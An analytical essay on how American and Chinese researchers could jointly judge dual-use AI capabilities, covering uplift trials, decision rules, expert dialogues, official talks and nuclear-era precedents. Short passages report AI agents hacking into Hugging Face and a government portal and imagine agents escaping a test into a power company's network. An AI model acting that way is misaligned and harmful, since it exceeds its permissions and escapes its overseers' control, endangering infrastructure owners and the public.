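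Uplift studies can also use computer tasks, and their results differ greatly from those of the Boston laboratory trial. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave biology questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and harder programming tasks to 47 people with a scientific background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet. In the Boston trial, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. The models available there included OpenAI's o3. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, points out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about problems in their own specialities.

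The choice of stand-in can therefore decide the test's outcome. The laboratory result should count for more when the concern is a novice working alone at a bench, because it is closer to the harm. The computer-based result is more relevant to a group that can hire a trained technician and mainly lacks a designer. Because these are different harmful uses, researchers who describe the use carefully have less room to argue about the task later.

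### Fixing the decision rule

In the Boston trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, and a ratio above 1 would mean the AI group did better. With only nine successes in total, chance has a large influence, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

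Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose that American and Chinese researchers had to turn these figures into a finding, and that they already agreed the harm was severe enough. The verdict would depend on the rule they had chosen:

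| Rule | Core sequence (0.24 to 2.62) | Typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use if the whole interval lies above 1 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dual-use unless the interval excludes a doubling | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out |
| Dual-use unless the interval excludes a tripling | Ruled out | Ruled out |

All three rules are defensible. The first treats the capability as harmless until someone shows otherwise, which suits a developer with a product to release. The other two require evidence of safety. These are more sensible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because missing a real danger would do far more harm than temporarily restricting a harmless model. Researchers could also use a rule that considers only whether AI is more likely than not to help at all. The verdict would then be yes, because the pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that AI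 helps with a typical task.

Once the results are in, each side can see which rule favours it. If the tested model is American, American participants will be tempted to favour the first rule and Chinese participants the second. If the model is Chinese, these preferences will be reversed. Before the test, nobody knows which rule will help whom, particularly if the same rule will apply to models from both countries.

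The rule also needs a minimum trial size. A very small trial produces a very wide interval, so by recruiting few people a developer could avoid an unwelcome verdict under the first rule, and a rival could keep suspicion alive under the second. The Boston trial was the largest of its kind and was still too small. Its planners assumed that about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it would complete the core sequence, and outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Actual success was much rarer, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial with a good chance of detecting that would need roughly 300 people in each group instead of about 75, and two countries could share the cost.

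Another reason to fix the rule early is that a trial with many measurements nearly always yields some results that each side can cite. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was 80% against 63%, which met the standard. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Someone who wanted to find uplift could quote only these figures, and someone who wanted to deny it could quote only the main result. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance, so readers can tell which result the trial was designed to measure.

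The researchers changed some criteria during the study. For instance, after the laboratory work had ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure because of a limit in the materials they had supplied. They could not have steered the result, because they made the change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. In a joint test, both sides should have to approve such a change under the same conditions.

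### Running the test

In a joint test, both sides work on one trial. This gives the most convincing result, but it is expensive and requires people, and sometimes models, to cross a border. In parallel testing, each side runs the same test at home and the two exchange results. This is easier to arrange, but each side must trust that the other ran the test it described. The details of a test can be sensitive, so participants may also have to withhold some of them from one another.

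Hong and colleagues protected their trial against their own bias in ways that rivals could copy. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups using public random numbers, published at times the team had registered beforehand, so anyone can check that nobody rigged the draw. The staff who judged the samples did not know which came from the group with AI. Only the two coordinators who carried the samples knew, and in a joint trial each side could appoint one. The random numbers came from a US government agency, so a Chinese partner might want to combine them with numbers from a Chinese source. If both sides agreed on the method in advance, the draw would be fair as long as at least one of the two sources was honest.

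For parallel tests, the two sides could start with an open-weight model that both can download. If their scores differ, the difference must come from how they ran the test or from chance, and they can look for the cause without revealing anything about their other models. Each side would test its own systems only after this step.

A human trial is hard to copy from one country to another. The Boston participants worked in English, and a model may be more helpful in one language than in another. The comparison group is a bigger problem. Both groups in Boston named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and China blocks YouTube. A novice in Beijing with "only the internet" would have different videos to learn from, so the same model could give more or less uplift there. The researchers would have to choose between giving everyone the same resources, which makes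 the results comparable, and giving participants what people in their country actually use, which makes the results realistic. I expect most statisticians would prefer to give everyone the same resources in a first test.

### Reporting the result and recording dissent

Any report that both sides can sign needs to state the capability, the models and their dates, the kind of user, the tools available to the comparison group, the stand-in task, the results with their uncertainty interval, and the verdict. For the Boston trial, the report could state that mid-2025 models from three American developers gave novices no demonstrated uplift in the core steps of making a harmless virus, but that the trial does not rule out a doubling. Under the second rule, the verdict would be "may be dual-use".

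The report should also give the date of the next review, which would already be due for the Boston trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Boston participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that 2026 models do better. No randomised laboratory trial of the newer models appears to be public yet, so the Boston result is the best available evidence but out of date.

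The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial from November 2026, in which the American company Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, on paper only, with either its own model Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The Beam group had a lower top score and fewer plans that scored above zero. This suggests that Beam adds little danger given that Kimi K3 already exists, though the sample was small. But a joint finding would need to establish whether either model gives uplift over the internet alone, which this comparison can't show.

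Participants who disagree with a verdict should say which step they object to and what result would change their minds. Otherwise the group may weaken its finding until everyone can sign it. Disagreements about the reasons for a result are also worth recording. Hong and colleagues suggest that hands-on skills are hard to learn from text and that novices struggle to recognise bad answers, though the models in their study also recommended wrong DNA sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues put more weight on the bad advice. If the main barrier is hands-on skill, better models may change little and a review every two years might be enough, but if it is bad advice, the finding could be wrong within months.

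### Channels between laboratories and testing institutes

Companies and allied governments already do parts of this among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, helped to fund the Boston trial. In 2025 its members, all American, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A company that notices a worrying new skill in its model can warn its competitors before it appears in theirs. The companies share this information privately, so outsiders have little evidence of what they have found or whether they agreed about it.

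Governments have their own network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In its joint exercises, several institutes ran the same tests on the same models in a number of languages and compared results. They mainly wanted to improve the tests, and one lesson was that small differences in how an institute sets up a test can change the score. This is useful for rivals seeking a joint finding, because they could easily mistake an honest difference in set-up for cheating.

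In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models complied too readily with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions. The tests mostly concerned how the models behave rather than how much they could help an attacker, so they produced no finding on dual use. They do show that competitors can test each other's models without handing them over, though no Chinese company took part.

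China's work runs mostly in parallel with that of the Western institutes. Its counterpart to them is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces to a group of leading Chinese AI experts. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. The think tank tested safeguards, whereas the British institute uses a simulated network to test what a model can do. The two kinds of result would complement each other, but nobody can compare the scores directly.

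Chinese and Western AI safety efforts have a few points of contact. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, joined the safety pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Western testers can also examine open-weight Chinese models without asking anyone, as Reflection did with Kimi K3, while most of the leading American models can't be downloaded. According to the newsletter, an expert committee of the China-based World Internet Conference has proposed cross-border evaluations under the United Nations. In the CISS collection, Xiao Qian makes a more modest request for joint discussions between China and the United States on evaluation and safety testing. The allied institutes' exercises were also largely about methods, which researchers could discuss before either government lets foreign testers examine its companies' best models.

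## Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI and their route to governments

American and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss the dangers of AI since at least 2019. Some meetings are for security specialists, some are for scientists, and some have included company staff, so the participants' knowledge differs, as do the results. The two governments have also held official talks on AI, once in 2024 and again from September 2026. Comparing the official and unofficial talks gives a rough idea of how much the experts have affected policy.

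### Security experts from Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, which produced the parallel glossaries, began in October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which the American side published in early 2024, describes two teams of experts on national-security technology who meet in neutral countries. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the work. The teams kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of American president, and held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024. The leading figures in the early years were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings.

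The teams ask how each country decides to use AI in its national-security systems, and whether they can agree on limits. By early 2024 they had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the law of war, including its bans on attacking civilians and on causing them harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that humans should keep appropriate control over such weapons and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams worked discreetly, partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

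These agreements cover how armies should use AI, not what AI can do, which is the subject of a joint finding. Brookings came closer to that subject when it suggested that the governments use the official talks to discuss AI systems that could help someone attack a hospital's computers or release a dangerous pathogen.

Scenario exercises would suit this group. Participants act out an imagined crisis and explain at each step what they would assume and whom they would call. Retired generals and diplomats know how a military command reacts to confusing news, and nobody has to reveal how a model works. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. An exercise could also help researchers choose which capabilities to test. If the players cannot tell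 whether an AI agent inside a power company's network is acting on anyone's orders, the ability to break into networks unsupervised should be among the first capabilities tested.

One criticism of the dialogue is that few of its participants train AI models, so they may not know what the newest ones can do. The organisers' published replies mostly address instead whether people outside government can affect policy at all. Edelman, who now directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Brookings that a Track II group can never claim more access than officials have, but can hope to contribute better ideas. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, added that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive.

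Neither reply makes up for the participants' lack of laboratory knowledge. That knowledge matters a lot for judging whether a model could help a novice make a virus, but it hardly matters for a rule about who may launch nuclear weapons, because there the participants need to understand military command more than AI.

Another criticism is that Chinese participants may simply repeat their government's position. For example, Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that in separate semi-official talks on nuclear arms, Chinese academics told American scholars and retired officials that China's policies were unchanged and that Western assessments of them were "exaggerations". American participants are freer to criticise their own government. Hass, for instance, publicly called the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic".

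Brookings openly acknowledges that both teams worked with official positions in their glossaries. Participants close to the state are useful for learning what Beijing might accept. But a joint finding needs people who can change their minds when they see the test results, which is hard for someone who has to defend a government's position.

### Company staff in Geneva

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that three North American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had taken part in confidential talks with Chinese experts at two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The companies sent scientists and policy staff, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

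The participants discussed where technical cooperation might be possible and how to encourage investment in safety research. According to the newspaper, they also worked on policy proposals that fed into discussions around two official events in 2023, a UN Security Council meeting on AI and Britain's AI safety summit. One attendee said American, British and Chinese officials knew of the talks. The participants published no statement, so outsiders have little more than attendees' recollections and cannot check whether anyone at the official events used the proposals.

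These meetings included American laboratory staff who could describe what they saw in their own models, knowledge that the Brookings dialogue mostly lacks. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the Chinese participants could mostly offer an academic or official view of what Chinese companies were doing. This gap matters more now than in 2023, because Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI have since released much stronger models.

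One participant defended the choice of invitees by arguing that nobody could set international standards for AI safety unless these actors agreed, and that others would follow if they did. The argument is more plausible for the American companies, which were speaking for themselves. Tsinghua cannot commit ByteDance to anything, but the Chinese state could, which is one reason an organiser might want state-backed institutions to take part.

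### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior scientists, most of them academics. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first one in 2023. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The discussions are private, but the participants sign their conclusions by name and publish them. The main statements from this circle of scientists are:

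| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should register the most advanced models. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should cross five red lines. |
| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require proof of safety above set thresholds, and fund research on checking safety claims. |
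| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should give assurances of safety before release, and countries should agree on red lines that they can verify. |
| London, April 2026 | Countries should guard against large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. |

Two of the five Beijing red lines directly concern dual-use capabilities. The signatories wrote that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or violate the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. They also wrote that none should "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The other three lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their developers and regulators about crossing the other lines.

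The line on weapons combines uplift with severity, much as the tests for a dual-use capability do. But the signatories did not define "substantially" or say which tools to compare the AI system with. The line also refers to "design", whereas the Boston trial tested whether novices could carry out the laboratory work. A model could cross the line by improving a trained chemist's plans, even if it gave a novice no help in a laboratory.

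The line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do alone, so a model that only helps a human hacker doesn't cross it, however much it helps. Claude Mythos Preview comes closer because it worked alone in the British institute's test, but the test network was undefended, so its success does not show that it could cause serious losses in the real world. Careful scientists could therefore disagree about whether the model has crossed the line.

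A ban on the ability itself might also deprive defenders of a useful tool if developers kept every model safely below the line. Anthropic's partners use the model's skill at finding flaws to repair software. In Shanghai, the signatories moved towards judging a system's behaviour by both its capability and its propensity, meaning how inclined it is to act in a certain way. That would allow a capable model if its developer could show that it won't attack anyone unprompted. It offers less protection against people who want to attack, who were the main concern in London.

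The Beijing signatories asked researchers to develop ways of measuring each red line before models came close to it, and they put the burden on developers to show that their systems would not cross one. This resembles a decision rule that treats a capability as dual-use until the evidence rules it out. The signatories did not choose a test, set a minimum trial size, or name a body to decide. Their statement therefore records agreement on which capabilities are too dangerous, but it does not establish whether any model has them.

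These scientists know more about the technology than the security experts do, although academics don't see unreleased models. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was among the signatories in Beijing, so the series has reached at least one company that the Geneva meetings did not.

### How a finding could reach officials

If one of these groups produced a joint finding, for example that the best models can now break into a defended network without help, the easiest way to bring it to a government would be for a participant to call someone they know. Hass worked on Xi's last state visit to the United States before the Trump administration's talks, and Edelman is also a former official. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments. On the Chinese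 side, Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work in science and education.

A letter of praise does not show that Xi takes Yao's advice on red lines, and a dialogue participant's government contacts may be in the wrong office. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments discussed AI within their trade consultations. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (The US-China AI dialogue begins), a report from Taiwan, names Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng as the leaders. A retired general with excellent Pentagon contacts may not know who prepares the Treasury's papers on AI.

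Shared vocabulary also helps a finding reach governments, because officials have to understand it in the same way as the people who wrote it. The two governments have not settled on a name for the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", and announced that the two leaders had agreed to this wording. The Chinese foreign ministry called the same talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans in almost every field, and some doubt that such systems will exist soon. A finding would be less likely to be misread if it avoided both terms and described the task a model can do and the harm that could follow.

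In a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas developed a theory of why officials would listen to experts. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy in that field. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that governments turn to such experts when a complex problem or a sudden shock leaves them uncertain. The experts explain what is happening and what the options are, which helps governments work out what they want. Some of the experts then take government posts, which makes their view part of how government routinely works. If experts in several countries share the view, their governments' policies move closer together.

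Haas's earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean found that governments adopted stronger controls where marine scientists had gained influence. Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear arms control in the same 1992 issue. He argued that American strategists developed the idea that two enemies could both become safer by limiting their weapons and persuaded their own government of it, and that the idea then spread to Moscow, partly through unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The experts Adler studied formed a national community rather than an international one, and leaders still had to find the idea politically useful. On his account, Chinese and American AI experts would not need to form a single group, as long as each side could persuade its own government of the same thing.

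The scientists who signed the red lines fit Haas's definition fairly well, but AI researchers as a whole do not, because equally eminent researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, has long dismissed many of these fears. Officials who dislike one group's advice can easily find another group to consult.

The theory is also hard to test, because experts have proposed so many things that governments will eventually do some of them, even without expert influence. Better evidence of influence would be an official text that copies an unusual detail from an expert proposal, a negotiator's account of where an idea came from, or a policy change that is difficult to explain any other way.

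### The official talks of 2024

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By then the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was more than four years old, and Brookings had recently published suggestions for the agenda. If the unofficial experts had much influence, the official meeting should at least have been well prepared.

According to Hass, the Biden administration tried an official AI dialogue with China only once, and the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. Their public statements afterwards support his account, since the American side raised China's misuse of AI while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. Hass helps to run an unofficial dialogue, so he has some reason to find fault with an official one. But his account also reflects badly on his own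 group's influence at the time, which makes it more believable.

The unofficial dialogues' best candidate for a success came six months later. Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and, in the White House's words quoted by Asia Financial, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached this understanding by early 2024 at the latest, months before the leaders did. The official talks in Geneva probably did not lead to the statement, since observers did not believe the talks had covered nuclear decisions.

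However, the US government could have proposed the same statement to Beijing without help from Brookings. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The statement also fits Haas's theory poorly, because neither leader needed scientific advice to know that he wanted to keep control of his nuclear weapons.

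The unofficial teams may still have made agreement easier by assuring each government that the other would not treat the sentence as a trap. That influence would have been diplomatic rather than scientific. Historians would need drafts of the statement or its negotiators' recollections to confirm it.

The statement's importance is also disputed. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi* that it was the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the United States and China. This is an exaggeration, because Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1998 not to aim their nuclear weapons at each other's countries. The statement does seem to be the first nuclear understanding between the two countries to deal with AI. Neither government explained how the other could verify that it was complying.

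### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing earlier in 2026. Edelman thought it remarkable that a technology was among the top five issues on the leaders' agenda. He also noted that Chinese officials now say AI is moving too fast for their government to keep up, as American officials have said for years. Haas's theory holds that this kind of uncertainty makes governments look for experts.

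On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That protects the talks on AI risk from the worst of the dispute over chips, but it also removes the subject on which China most wants a concession. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Xi's visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. The next day, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published a similar account.

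Experts had suggested a similar channel well before this, but Bessent's staff could have thought of one without an AI expert. In early 2024 Brookings asked which channels the governments should use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake made in one country began to circulate in the other. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 on a hotline for problems in handling cybercrime cases.

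Two other causes are easier to see. The first is a series of hacking incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. After that, any official could imagine the same thing happening to a Chinese ministry. The second is that the politics became easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such discussions. Haas would expect officials to seek advice after a shock, so the July incident is compatible with his theory, but there is no evidence here that they turned to the people from the unofficial dialogues.

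A joint finding could make the channel more useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If an American official called Beijing to explain that a company's agents had escaped during a test and entered a Chinese power company's network by themselves, a Chinese official might reasonably suspect a cover story for an intelligence operation. The explanation would be more believable if researchers from both countries had already found that models of that class can do such things without orders. But the same finding would also make a real attacker's excuse more believable, so the two sides would still have to examine the records of the incident.

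Bessent's plan for November is closer to the scientists' work. He said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as well as ways to keep human judgement in command. In 2024, Xu and Sun had recommended that scientists move the talks towards benchmarks and testing protocols, and the Beijing signatories had asked for tests of their red lines. The order of events again suggests influence. This topic also fits the theory better than nuclear command does, because officials need technical advice on testing.

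But companies and government institutes in both countries had been testing models for years and could have suggested an exchange themselves. The public accounts don't show where Bessent's idea came from. Perhaps more importantly, such an exchange would need staff who know how to run the tests. Researchers who had already compared results on an open-weight model could then give the two governments a working method and a list of the mistakes they made while developing it.

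### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also resembles the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' understanding that weapons using AI should stay under appropriate human control.

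However, the evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. This statement could refer to military use of AI or to AI agents escaping the control of companies. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (An algorithm must not decide on life and death), from Centrum.cz, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

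Bessent did not define human involvement either. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have spent years on this kind of question, and their different definitions of an autonomous weapon show how widely the answers can vary. If the leaders' advisers had drawn closely on that work, the result would probably include at least one definition. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

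### What is operational now

The incident channel does not appear to be operating yet. On 16 November VOA, citing Reuters, reported that it was not operational and that the two sides had so far relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. No announcement of its opening has followed. The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who will staff each end of the channel.

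Direct contact may be enough when both officials are available and on good terms. It is less reliable in a crisis, when a dedicated line would be most useful, but even a dedicated line works only if someone is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues sensibly recommend, in the full title of their article, that Washington and Beijing form "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Regular calls about minor incidents would also give technical staff practice explaining what a model did.

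The two governments have held one round of the official dialogue, in September. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round and said the two sides were preparing it within the trade consultations. On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. No public report has yet confirmed that it took place, or that the governments have exchanged any testing methods. For now, sharing tests between the two countries depends on what researchers can do with published methods and open-weight models.

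Some critics worry, given such slow progress, that talks replace action. The Trump administration can point to a dialogue with China while the president opposes, in words VOA quotes, "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to rein in the leading laboratories and says this cannot wait until 2027. The scientists' record gives the critics some support, because the scientists asked in 2024 and again in 2025 for proof of safety before release, and no agreement between the two governments requires it.

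Edelman replies that the unofficial dialogue exists to make progress and, where appropriate, to give governments ideas, and that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake. Hass wants the governments to align their agendas before they meet, to avoid repeating the failure of 2024. Neither man promises a treaty, and Chan thinks a grand bargain on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Their case is reasonable as long as the talks do not delay anything that each country could do alone. For example, each government can require its own companies to test their models without the other's permission.

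In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should now discuss a more demanding topic, what developers must do before they release a system. Officials would then have to name the capabilities developers should test for, and they would need researchers to tell them which tests are good.

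## How nuclear scientists separated civil from weapons work, 1939 to 1972

Nuclear physicists had to judge which of their discoveries had military uses long before AI researchers did, and historians can now compare those judgements with the archives and later measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting at which experts found the comparison between nuclear technology and AI informative but incomplete. Five cases between 1939 and 1972 are still useful because they show what happened to technical judgements when scientists faced secrecy, rivalry or new data.

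### Withholding fission results, 1939-40

At the end of 1938, chemists and physicists in Germany, Sweden and Denmark discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. The practical importance of this discovery depended on how many new neutrons each split releases, which nobody had measured. If, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction keeps going and could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb.

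Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain and then to New York, had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried to put this into practice.

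Only two groups were then measuring the neutrons from fission, one at Columbia University and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled writing that there should be no publication if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that perhaps steps should be taken, that nobody had decided anything, and that he might send a cable later. Two days afterwards Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, told Joliot-Curie about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

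The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to a delay, and at the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would withhold them from publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

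Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His team needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. The French also thought the secret was already out, because a news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had seen the crucial neutrons. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

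Later that month they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and possibly in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Joliot-Curie's judgement about bombs was reasonable then, because physicists still imagined a weapon containing tons of natural uranium. Szilard was asking colleagues to give up credit and funding because of a danger that Fermi, who worked alongside him, thought remote.

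The war led physicists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission after September 1939, but Americans carried on. When Szilard asked a US government committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactor design. Columbia's George Pegram then asked Fermi not to publish his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium.

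In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step in Turner's process because they had not seen its connection with fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just become chairman of the National Research Council's subcommittee on uranium publications. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His referees approved the harmless papers and circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government official taking part.

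Breit's restrictions on publication held, and they may have mattered a good deal. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, because Germany never gave its uranium project anything like the resources of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. The secrecy also misled Allied physicists in France and Britain, who neglected carbon too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed that it had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

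### Dangerous and safe activities, 1946

After the war the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy without every country getting the bomb. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group. Its most influential scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority carry out all the dangerous activities and leave the safe ones to nations and companies. It is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it.

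*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into a weapon. By this test, even uranium mining was dangerous, as were enriching uranium, running reactors that make plutonium, extracting the plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The report classed small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine as safe. Large power reactors were a marginal case, but it accepted them as safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel and had some supervision.

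The line had two technical grounds. The first was that nobody could make a bomb or generate atomic power without uranium, so an authority that controlled uranium could control the rest. That reasoning has held up well. The second was denaturing, which means mixing the explosive material with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Because the isotopes behave alike chemically, a country needs a large, specialised plant to separate them.

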